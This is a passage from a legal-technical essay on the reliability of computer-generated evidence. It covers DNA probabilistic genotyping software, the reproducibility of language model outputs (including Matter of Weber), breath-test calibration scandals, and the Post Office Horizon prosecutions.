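*Pickett* is inconsistent on this question. Near the beginning, the Appellate Division wrote that analysts discovered the STRmix errors after a court forced the developers to reveal the code. Later it conceded that testing had detected them first. Buckleton went further in *Caneiro*, testifying that users had found all of the miscodes and code reviewers none. The known faults came to light in several ways:

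| Fault | How it came to light | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| FST: mathematical problem, 2011 | Laboratory staff noticed it after casework began | Could skew results; the laboratory re-coded parts of the program |
| FST: discarded markers | Adams read the code | Too-high ratios according to critics; cosmetic according to the laboratory |
| STRmix: Queensland fault, 2015 | Testing, by the Appellate Division's later account | Sixty cases and twenty-four new ratios, by a disputed count |
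| STRmix: three faults, dates not given | A California criminologist recalculated results | Minor, according to Buckleton |

The record on STRmix favours testing the program over reading its source code, though the evidence comes mainly from its developers, since the court's concession cited an article whose lead author had written the original program. Adams had told the court in *Pickett* that his 2015 review of STRmix found problems he could not have learned about any other way, but he never substantiated this in *Caneiro*. Reading the code has more support in the case of FST, which the laboratory had validated and used for years without disclosing that it discarded markers.

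Tests on known samples can miss a fault that changes the size of a ratio without reversing its direction. Suppose each of twenty markers gives a ratio of 10, for a combined ratio of 10^20. If a fault drops two of them, the combined ratio falls to 10^18. That is a hundred times too low, but it still correctly includes the true contributor, so a test that checks only whether the ratio is above 1 will not detect the error. Tests can also miss a rule that applies only in unusual samples, such as FST's cut-off, which would keep a marker with a sum of 0.969 and discard one with a sum of 0.971.

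The California criminologist Steven Myers used a method that falls between reading the source code and testing the program. He took individual samples and repeated every STRmix calculation in Microsoft Excel. This partly answers the argument in *Pickett* that no true likelihood ratio exists to compare with the program's answer. The published formulas have a correct answer for a given set of data and assumptions, so a mistake in the program's arithmetic would make its answer differ from Excel's. The same check could have exposed FST's discarded markers if someone had tried it on a sample that triggered the rule for discarding them, but outsiders did not have the program. Recalculation cannot show that the formulas are sound, because Excel would reproduce any error in them, such as an underestimate of how often alleles go missing.

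Reading code has the same limitation, and it does not show whether a laboratory chose suitable settings or the right number of contributors. Reviewers also cannot realistically read every line. Adams had three days in *Caneiro*, while Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's code would take eight and a half years. Reviewers therefore have to choose which parts to examine, and finding no faults in those parts is weak evidence that the rest is sound.

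Reading source code is most useful when the reviewer can also run the program. Someone who had noticed the 0.97 rule in FST could have prepared a sample just above the limit and measured how much the ratio changed. A tester who hadn't seen the code would have had no reason to try that sample. Adams and the laboratory disagreed about the rule's effect, which a reader could not easily measure without a working copy. Defendants have often received only the code or only the program. Cybergenetics offered Pickett's expert the code without the means to run it, and Anderson's lawyers could run the program but could not see the code.

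## Whether the same input gives the same output again

An expert who can run a program can also run it twice, whether or not anyone has disclosed the source code. Reproducibility is whether the same input and settings give the same output, or one within a known range, when someone runs the system again. In practice, people use the word for three different checks:

- In a repeat run, someone puts the same input through the same system with the same settings. Scientists call close agreement among repeat runs repeatability.
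- In a comparison, a second laboratory or a different program analyses the same input, often with other settings or another statistical model.
- In a replay, someone reconstructs one particular past run and tries to get exactly the output that a party has offered in court.

A system can pass one check and fail another. A DNA program may give steady results in repeat runs and still disagree with a rival program. A chatbot may answer consistently for months until the company withdraws the model, after which nobody can reproduce its answers.

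### Why two runs of a DNA program differ

STRmix and TrueAllele estimate a genotype's weight by random search, much as a poll estimates public opinion from a sample. If the true weight is p and the program takes N independent rounds, the estimate is typically off by about √(p(1−p)/N). With 1,000 rounds and a true weight of 98%, the typical error is 0.4 percentage points, which hardly changes the likelihood ratio. A genotype with a true weight of 0.1% would come up about once in 1,000 rounds, but one run might visit it three times and triple the ratio, while another might never visit it and give a ratio of zero. Real searches are much longer, but each round resembles the one before, so it adds less information than an independent round would.

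A ratio of zero should therefore be checked. In *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, STRmix returned zero in 17% of comparisons involving mixtures with two estimated contributors and 9% of those with three. Some of these zeros occurred because the mixture lacked one of the person's alleles, and others because the search had failed to find the true genotype.

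Computers generate these random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, software version, input and settings, the program makes the same proposals in the same order and arrives at the same ratio. A laboratory that stores the seed can therefore replay a run exactly. But if the search missed the right genotype by chance, rerunning it with the same seed will miss it again. To find out how much the result depends on chance, an analyst has to change the seed and keep everything else fixed.

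Perlin and colleagues measured this variation in TrueAllele at 0.305 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about a factor of two. Riman, Bright and colleagues repeated interpretations at NIST, the FBI and the New Zealand institute behind STRmix for *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The likelihood ratios varied because of the random sampling, and using different computers added no further variation. Susik (2022) observed changes of up to tenfold when the software ran twice on the same case at default settings. A more efficient search with a stricter stopping rule cut the variation by about a factor of ten without taking longer.

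*Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* describes running another program twice on each of 72 mixtures. For true contributors, the larger likelihood ratio was no more than twice the smaller in 94.4% of mixtures, and the widest gap was between 983 million and 3.33 billion. For non-contributors, the widest gap was larger, a factor of 10.7, but both ratios were below one in ten thousand trillion, so the difference would not matter to a jury.

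A tenfold change in the likelihood ratio matters more when the ratio is small. If 10,000 people, including the suspect, are equally likely to be the source before the evidence is considered, a ratio of 100 raises the suspect's probability to about 1%, and a ratio of 1,000 raises it to about 9%.

### Different users of one program

The people who prepare the input usually cause more variation than the random search does. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, participants from different laboratories analysed the same two samples. For the sample with plenty of DNA, their likelihood ratios ranged from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29. For the sample with little DNA, five participants excluded the person of interest or called the comparison inconclusive, while others reported ratios from 20,000 to 8 million favouring him as a contributor. The number of contributors that participants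 assumed had the largest effect, followed in order by leaving out some markers, differences in how laboratories read the peaks, and variation between runs.

*A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* reports a wider spread for a program called LRmix. Its users got ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion for the same mixture, mostly because they made different choices. Repeat runs within a single laboratory would not reveal this problem, since the same analysts would probably make the same choices each time.

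### Different programs on the same sample

Some disagreement between programs comes from their mathematics. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, ratios from EuroForMix and STRmix for the same mixture generally differ by less than a factor of ten. They differ more for some non-contributors, who get ratios near 1 from EuroForMix and much lower ones from STRmix. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023) traces this gap to how each program handles quantities it does not know, such as each person's share of the DNA. Writing θ for those quantities, the two ratios are:

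EuroForMix: LR = max P(E|Hp, θ) / max P(E|Hd, θ)

STRmix: LR = average of P(E|Hp, θ) / average of P(E|Hd, θ)

In its most common use, EuroForMix picks the values of θ that best fit each hypothesis. For a non-contributor, it can pick a share of the DNA so small that all of the person's alleles could plausibly be missing, and the prosecution's hypothesis then fits almost as well as the defence's. STRmix averages over the possible values, including the many larger shares at which the missing alleles count heavily against the prosecution's hypothesis. A third program, with almost the same biological model as STRmix but a different search method, gave ratios close to STRmix's.

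This difference probably accounts for some of EuroForMix's 209 weak false inclusions in the NIST test, and misuse of the program may account for others. A footnote in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), a letter from the STRmix group, points out that the NIST researchers acknowledged misusing EuroForMix and published partial corrections.

*TrueAllele® and STRmix™* (Orozco, 2023) compares the two commercial programs on 36 laboratory mixtures of DNA from two to five people. The TrueAllele results came from a California crime laboratory's validation study, and Orozco ran the same mixtures through two versions of STRmix. Each analysis was repeated until two likelihood ratios fell within a factor of 100 of each other. For mixtures of two to four people, this took an average of about two and a half runs with STRmix and four with TrueAllele.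 The rule is lenient, and a laboratory that reports only the agreeing pair hides how many earlier runs disagreed.

For true contributors, a test of averages found no significant difference between the programs, but individual results differed by a factor of up to about 180 billion. Orozco treated any ratio between 1/10,000 and 10,000 as inconclusive, and by that standard the three sets of results led to different conclusions in 76 of 360 comparisons. Almost all the disagreements were between a correct answer and an inconclusive one. Neither program falsely included anyone, and each version of STRmix falsely excluded one person.

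### Thompson's case study

The best-documented disagreement in a real case comes from a federal drug prosecution in California. DNA on a package of drugs favoured the defendant, so the prosecutors asked the judge to exclude it. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes the results. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed, while TrueAllele calculated that it was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population.

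William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, attributed the gap to several modelling choices, including peak-height thresholds, the estimated shares of DNA and a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some markers. The developers of both programs answered that the main cause was the threshold. Laboratories measure peak height in relative fluorescence units (rfu), and this one ignored peaks below 40 rfu when it used STRmix. According to Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, that left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 markers, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks at all 21. Both sides then ran STRmix again with other thresholds:

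| Program and threshold | Peaks | Assumed contributors | Strength of exclusion | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 2 | 3.35 | Perlin's group |
| STRmix, 40 rfu | 24 | 2 | 24 | Laboratory in the case |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | about 35 | 2 | 125,000 | STRmix group |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | about 35 | 3 | 20 | STRmix group |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 2 | 30.5 million | Perlin's group |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 2 | 4.8 million | Perlin's group |
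| TrueAllele, no fixed threshold | 210 | 2 | 1.2 to 16.7 million | Cybergenetics |

The threshold explains most of the gap. Perlin, Butt and Wilson also argued that more data yields more information, but their own figures only partly fit that claim, because lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and weakened the exclusion. The assumed number of contributors also had a very large effect. At 25 rfu, assuming a third contributor cut the figure from 125,000 to 20.

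The STRmix group considered the original results concordant because both programs favoured exclusion, but the two numbers would mean very different things to a jury. If other evidence gave a 50% chance that the defendant had handled the package and left DNA, a figure of 24 would reduce that chance to 4%, and 1.2 million would reduce it to less than one in a million.

Thompson recommended that analysts rerun samples like this one with different thresholds and report any significant difference. The STRmix group objected that a lower threshold lets in false peaks along with real ones, so the analyst ends up with several ratios and no way of knowing which is best. They also worried that analysts would choose the ratio they liked. That is a real risk if an analyst picks a setting after seeing the results, but it would be much smaller if the laboratory fixed a few alternative settings in advance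 and always reported the results from all of them. Thompson and the STRmix group agree that only tests on known samples can show which threshold works better.

No court settled the dispute. The prosecutors dropped the more serious charge, which depended on the DNA, and the judge accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

### The Hillary prosecution

A New York murder case raised the same problem with the prosecution on the other side. Someone strangled twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam in October 2011, and prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former partner of the boy's mother. The only DNA that might have connected him came from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand. The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude him, so it sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele results were inconclusive. After the indictment, prosecutors turned to John Buckleton,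 the STRmix developer, and his program gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor.

According to Catena (2016), in *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility*, STRmix needs six values specific to the laboratory that produced the data, but the state police had never done the internal validation that supplies them. Buckleton instead chose the values using other sources and his own experience, relying on what he called "the forgiveness of the system for slight inaccuracies". He set the drop-in rate, which is how often stray alleles appear, to zero. A higher rate would have helped Hillary, because stray DNA could then have explained some of the alleles he shared with the sample.

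Judge Felix Catena found that scientists generally accepted STRmix, so it passed the *Frye* test, but he excluded the result because nobody had validated the program for data from this laboratory. Prosecutors asked him to reconsider, complaining that they had no chance to present evidence about validation. He found that the record did not support their complaint (St. Lawrence County Court, *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA*, 2016). He acquitted Hillary of the murder on September 28, 2016, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

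The threshold was in dispute here too. Cybergenetics, a competitor, claimed that STRmix would have excluded Hillary at a threshold of 30 rfu instead of 50. Catena did not rely on that claim. He excluded the evidence because of the missing validation, which meant that nobody had established suitable settings for STRmix. That was a sounder reason than the disagreement between the two programs, which could not show which one was right.

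### Why a language model's answer changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the token with the highest score, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same answer.

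In practice, the same input often gives different outputs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

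The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the server divides up long sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore change a token's score slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that may reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

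When He and colleagues repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip, they got exactly the same result every time. This showed that the main cause was not the unpredictable order in which the chip's processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, accepted the diagnosis and adopted the method in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

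Saving the prompt and setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a court can reproduce an output exactly. A few repeat runs can also miss the variation. If eight runs in 1,000 give a different answer, ten repeats will all agree about 92% of the time.

### When the provider changes or withdraws the model

Most users reach a language model through a company's servers. The company may replace the model with a newer one under the same name, or alter the hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it, and users may not hear about the change. An expert who tests the service a year after it produced a disputed output may in effect be testing a different system.

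Some companies offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they eventually retire these too. After that, an outsider can inspect the saved answer but cannot ask the same model anything else. Court cases can easily outlast a model. In *Wakefield*, for example, New York's highest court ruled on the TrueAllele result twelve years after the killing. A party can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy. However, He and colleagues warn that changing the type of chip or the supporting software can change the numbers, so an exact replay may need the same chip type and software as well.

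DNA laboratories check new versions of their software by running old samples through them. Bright, Morawitz and colleagues (2022), in *Regression test of various versions of STRmix*, compared versions released over seven years and found very similar likelihood ratios for true contributors. They work with or for STRmix's developers, but other laboratories that keep the old versions can repeat the test. A company that uses a hosted language model could run a similar test with a fixed set of questions if it starts before the provider withdraws the old model.

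### Three answers from Copilot

The judge in *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York decision, did his own repeat runs of Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. The beneficiary of a family trust objected that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. His damages expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds of a 2004 sale would have earned in a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had used Copilot to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had asked it, say what sources it had used or explain how it worked.

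Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on a court computer what $250,000 invested in the fund on December 31, 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. It answered $949,070.97, and on two other court computers it answered $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. None of the decision's figures came from the fund's own records, so the test showed how much the answers varied but not whether any was correct. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

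Schopf had already rejected Ranson's opinion for other reasons, and damages no longer mattered because the trustee had not breached her duties. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. Ranson had testified that experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but he could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this testimony with *Wakefield*, where a full hearing had covered TrueAllele's mathematics and the published studies.

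That comparison shows why variation alone is a poor test of reliability. The three Copilot answers differed by about 0.3%, while two TrueAllele runs typically differ by a factor of about two. TrueAllele's variation is easier to defend because its makers have measured it and the method relies on random sampling. The growth of a fund between two dates has one correct answer, which anyone with the fund's published returns can work out on a spreadsheet, so Copilot's three answers could not all be right.

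Ranson's missing prompt was the more serious failing, because without it nobody could repeat his check. His assumptions also mattered much more than Copilot's inconsistency. He allowed $20,000 for the costs of the hypothetical 2004 sale, but the real sale in 2022 cost $38,070. Using that amount for the 2004 sale would have lowered the final figure by almost $70,000, while Copilot's three answers differed by only about $3,000. A spreadsheet with the same $20,000 assumption would have given the same wrong figure each time.

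### Consistent errors and harmless variation

Repeating a run can reveal random error but not fixed error. If each result is the correct value plus a fixed error b and a random error of typical size s, averaging n runs reduces the random error to about s/√n but leaves b unchanged. The Alcotest's buffer overflow, for example, would have produced the same wrong result from the same six readings every time. Setting a language model's temperature to 0 can make it repeat a false statement more consistently.

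How much random error a court can tolerate depends on the decision the output supports. If repeat measurements on a breath machine vary by 0.002, a driver who measures 0.160 is over the 0.08 limit in every run, but a driver at 0.080 could be above the limit in one run and below it in the next.

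## Operating and maintenance records

Nobody can repeat a driver's breath test a month later, so only the printed result and the machine's maintenance records remain. Those records show when a technician last calibrated the machine, what the technician compared it with and which checks it failed. In Massachusetts and New Jersey, failures in calibration and record-keeping cast doubt on tests of more than 40,000 people, although courts in both states had found the machine, the Alcotest, generally reliable.

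A validation study can't make up for missing maintenance records, because it gives an average over many runs. Suppose that one breath machine in a hundred has drifted out of calibration, that a drifted machine wrongly puts 30% of borderline drivers over the limit, and that a sound machine never does. A study of all the machines would report an error rate of 0.3% for borderline drivers. But each driver's risk was either 30% or zero, depending on the machine, and only the maintenance record can show which. If that record is missing, the court can't safely rely on the 0.3%, since an office that loses records may also be careless with its machines.

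### The withheld worksheets in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, the Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of the state police, calibrates breath-testing machines against vapour of known alcohol concentration. Officers used the Alcotest 7110 before 2011, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*, and the state then moved to the newer 9510. Hundreds of drivers challenged the 9510 in *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, and District Court Judge Robert Brennan heard their cases together.

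Brennan ruled in February 2017 that the machine and its source code were reliable. He was much less satisfied with the calibration work, because the office had no written protocol for it until September 2014. Without one, an outsider could not establish how far off a reading could be before a machine failed, or what a technician had to do after a failure. Two technicians could have certified the same machine by different rules. Brennan accepted results from machines calibrated after the protocol existed, but excluded results that relied on earlier calibrations unless prosecutors could prove in the individual case that the calibration was sound.

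Defence lawyers then learned that the office had withheld more than 400 worksheets recording failed calibrations. It should have disclosed these worksheets during the litigation, and Brennan had approved the later calibrations without seeing the worksheets. After an investigation, the state dismissed the head of the office.

A failed calibration casts doubt on earlier results. If a machine passes in June 2015 and fails in June 2016, it went wrong at some point in between, and every test from those twelve months is open to question. The failure does not prove that any driver's result was wrong, since calibration is meant to catch machines that need adjusting. If the defence receives only the worksheets from successful calibrations, it can't identify these periods of doubt, and an expert relying on those worksheets will calculate a failure rate of zero.

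Brennan reopened the matter and in 2019 extended the exclusion until the office reformed. The final exclusion covers machines last calibrated before April 18, 2019. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court then dealt with people who had already been convicted.

Lindsay Hallinan's breath test in 2013 read 0.23, nearly three times the legal limit. Rather than go to trial, she admitted to sufficient facts, a Massachusetts procedure in which a defendant concedes that the evidence could support a conviction. The judge continued the case for two years on conditions. In 2021 she asked to withdraw her admission because of what had emerged in *Ananias*. The trial court refused, but the state's highest court let her withdraw it.

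The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2024) has since summarised the reasoning in two steps. First, anyone whose conviction or guilty plea involved a result from an affected machine gets a conclusive presumption of "egregious government misconduct", so nobody has to prove again what the office did. Second, the defendant must show a reasonable probability that they would have refused to plead guilty had they known of the misconduct. Hallinan showed this even though the police had other signs that she was drunk, including red and glassy eyes.

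That outcome is hard to defend on accuracy alone. Her true level could have been under 0.08 only if the machine had read almost three times too high, and an error that large should be rare even in a badly maintained machine. The court was concerned with her decision to give up a trial, which she made without knowing that her lawyer might have been able to get the most damaging evidence excluded.

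Arizmendi, in *Criminal Legal News*, gives an estimate of 27,000 people affected and writes that they can withdraw their pleas or have their convictions revisited. Relief is less certain than that suggests, because the second step depends on the individual case. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), a man who had pleaded guilty in March 2017 relied on *Hallinan*, but the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the refusal of a new trial.

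### One thermometer in New Jersey

New Jersey's dispute was about a single step in calibration. A technician makes the test vapour by heating a solution of alcohol and water to 34°C. Each extra degree drives roughly 7% more alcohol into the vapour, so the technician has to use a thermometer whose accuracy someone else has established.

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a recognised reference standard, which in the United States usually means one kept by NIST. A police thermometer might have been compared with one in the manufacturer's laboratory, and that one with a thermometer that NIST had checked. If the uncertainties are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 degrees give a total of √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0025), or about 0.055 degrees. The thermometer's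 certificate records this history, and without it a technician has no basis for saying how wrong a reading could be.

New Jersey courts took these certificates seriously well before the scandal. *Chun* had required prosecutors to hand over calibration papers. In *State v. Holland*, after the police changed their brand of thermometer, an appeals court examined whether the new supplier's certificate was as good as the old supplier's at establishing traceability. It also checked that technicians had calibrated the two drivers' machines within the thermometer's two-year certification period.

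Marc Dennis, a New Jersey state police coordinator, calibrated Alcotests in five counties. In 2016 prosecutors charged him with skipping the thermometer check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty to drunk driving, challenged her conviction. In *State v. Cassidy*, the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Joseph Lisa, as special master and asked him whether omitting the check would "undermine or call into question the scientific reliability" of later breath tests. Lisa concluded that it would.

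The omission could hurt a driver. Suppose the solution is 0.7 degrees too cold, so its vapour contains about 4.5% less alcohol than the technician believes. The technician adjusts the machine to read 0.100 on vapour that is really about 0.0955, which makes every later reading nearly 5% too high. A driver at 0.077 then gets 0.0806, which the machine reports as 0.08. The check the machine runs before each driver's breaths could miss this, because it would read a 0.100 solution as just under 0.105, the top of the permitted range. A larger error should fail that check, unless the check's solution is also too cold.

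The State argued that other temperature probes in the process would catch a bad solution. The New Jersey Supreme Court pointed out that Draeger both made and calibrated those probes, while the thermometer's accuracy depended on a standard outside the company. If Draeger's own reference were off, all of its probes could agree and still be wrong. In November 2018, the court held that the State had not proved the results reliable without the thermometer check and ruled them inadmissible.

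Dennis had calibrated the machines used to test 20,667 people. More than 13,000 of their cases had ended in a guilty finding, by trial or by plea, according to a later order of the New Jersey Supreme Court. Nobody had shown that any of the results was wrong, and perhaps very few were. The ruling is still right on the burden of proof, because the State had written the procedure, employed Dennis to follow it and offered the results as evidence, while a driver could not find out years later how warm a solution had been.

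The documents required by *Chun* did not reveal the problem, because they included a calibration certificate and Dennis had signed his. A certificate records a technician's claim to have done the work. With a temperature log, an auditor could have looked for a missing value or the same reading to two decimals on forty machines. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the defence in a later drunk-driving appeal argued that *Cassidy* now obliges the State to keep the thermometer readings. The defendant also wanted two service reports that the police should have written in 2015, one when they sent a machine to the manufacturer and another when it came back.

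The doubt also affected later prosecutions, because a second drunk-driving conviction brings a heavier sentence if the first is valid. The New Jersey Appellate Division (2022) ordered that Thomas Zingis be resentenced as a first offender because the State had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that his earlier conviction was free of the tainted results. The New Jersey Supreme Court was still working out the consequences in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), six years after *Cassidy*.

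### Horizon and the missing cash

English law put the risk of missing records on the defendant. The effects were visible in the prosecutions of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt, and often as theft or false accounting. It investigated and prosecuted these cases itself. An estimated 736 people were prosecuted between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024).

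A shortfall of this kind is the calculated figure minus the cash counted, so it can appear because cash is missing or because the calculated figure is too high. The second happened at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A branch employee was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen stuck, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which added £32,000 to the calculated figure instead of £8,000 and left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Counting the cash again would have confirmed the shortfall, but the transaction log would have shown four identical entries.

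In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls and that its earlier version had been far from robust. He also found that Fujitsu employees could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version, an inserted transaction could look as if someone in the branch had made it. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter the accounts remotely. Its denials mattered because prosecutors relied on the idea that only the subpostmaster and staff could have altered them.

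Fujitsu kept an audit store with a detailed record of what happened at each terminal. These records could have distinguished a duplicated entry from a theft, but only the Post Office, as prosecutor, had a right to request them. Its contract covered a limited number of extracts a year, and it had to pay for any more. In many prosecutions, the Post Office never obtained the data for the branch in question. In others, it had some data and did not give it to the defence.

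Horizon handled nearly all transactions correctly, which is the kind of fact a validation study establishes, but that was little help in deciding who had stolen money. Suppose that out of 10,000 branches in a year, 20 have a large shortfall because someone took cash and another 20 have one because of a software fault. The software has failed in only 0.2% of branches, but investigators visit only the 40 with shortfalls, and in half of those nobody has taken anything. A system with a low overall error rate can have a very high error rate among the cases that reach court, because its errors can themselves lead to prosecutions.

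### Why the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions

In *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of forty-two former subpostmasters together in March 2021. It quashed thirty-nine convictions, holding that the defendants could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. Both grounds are forms of abuse of process, a doctrine that lets a court stop or undo a prosecution.

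The judges found that the Post Office knew of serious questions about Horizon's reliability. As a prosecutor, it had a duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that pointed away from guilt, and to disclose material that might help the defence. It did neither properly, and it kept assuring the courts that the system was robust. The judges found that it had in practice reversed the burden of proof by treating Horizon's figures as established losses and leaving the accused to prove that no money was missing, which they could not do without the records.

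Hamilton's own case shows how little evidence a prosecution could rest on. A Post Office investigator had found no sign that she stole anything, but the Post Office still charged her with theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on the condition that she did not blame Horizon.

The judgment also covers an attempt to destroy records. In 2013 the Post Office began holding regular calls to collect reports of Horizon faults. Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, learned of an instruction to shred the minutes and warned in writing that destroying them would breach a prosecutor's duties. The appeal judges treated his advice as further evidence of the Post Office's attitude to disclosure.

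Three of the forty-two lost their appeals because Horizon's figures had not been essential to their prosecutions, so the court considered the convictions safe. The resulting rule is fairly narrow, since a failure to investigate and disclose a computer's records undoes a conviction only when the case depended on that computer. In 2024 Parliament went further and quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute, without a case-by-case review.

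### The presumption that a computer was working

When the Post Office installed Horizon, the law still required some proof that a computer worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer's record inadmissible in a criminal case unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law.

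Nothing in the statute replaced it, so courts fell back on a common-law presumption. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes this as a rebuttable presumption that computers producing evidence "were operating correctly at the material time". The prosecution does not have to prove anything about the machine until someone offers evidence of a fault.

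The Law Commission reasoned that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. It also thought that the growing complexity of systems made section 69 difficult to comply with, especially for a party relying on someone else's computer. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect. Horizon does not fit the first conclusion, because a false shortfall looks the same as a real one.

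Even so, section 69 was a weak safeguard. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed a store detective with no computer training to vouch for a shop's tills. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997) the clock on a breath-testing machine was wrong by more than an hour, but the Lords held this irrelevant because it did not affect the alcohol reading. A Post Office manager could probably have satisfied the section by testifying that Horizon seemed to work normally. The subpostmasters lacked the logs of their own branches, and section 69 did not require anyone to produce them.

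The presumption is connected to failures of disclosure, because a prosecutor who need not prove that a system worked has little reason to pay for its audit data, and can't disclose data that it never obtained. Some lawyers still conclude that the presumption was not the real problem, and that the existing disclosure rules would have prevented the convictions if the Post Office had obeyed them. *Hamilton* gives this view some support, since the judges based their decision on failures of investigation and disclosure.

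The best argument for keeping the presumption is that so much evidence comes from ordinary devices. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister handling the matter in the House of Lords, made this argument in February 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records. Every day, criminal courts receive computer-generated evidence such as text messages, emails, medical records, vehicle-licensing printouts and police records. Often nobody disputes that evidence, and she feared that requiring proof for each item could "bring the criminal courts to a standstill".

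Levitt conceded the opposing side's main point, that a defendant finds it "extremely difficult" to prove that a computer was not working. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that rebutting the presumption takes evidence a person is unlikely to have without access to the system. In the next debate, in March, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without such access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A defendant may not know that a system's fault reports exist, though its owner can look them up at modest cost.

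These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different evidence. Few defendants dispute that a phone stored a text message correctly, and when one does, the other person's phone or the network's records may settle it. Horizon, by contrast, produced the only evidence that a loss had happened. Levitt herself saw "a very different case" for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

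### The review up to mid-2026

The government opened its review with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from January to April that year. The government had announced no change by the following winter, and members of the Lords tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to force one.

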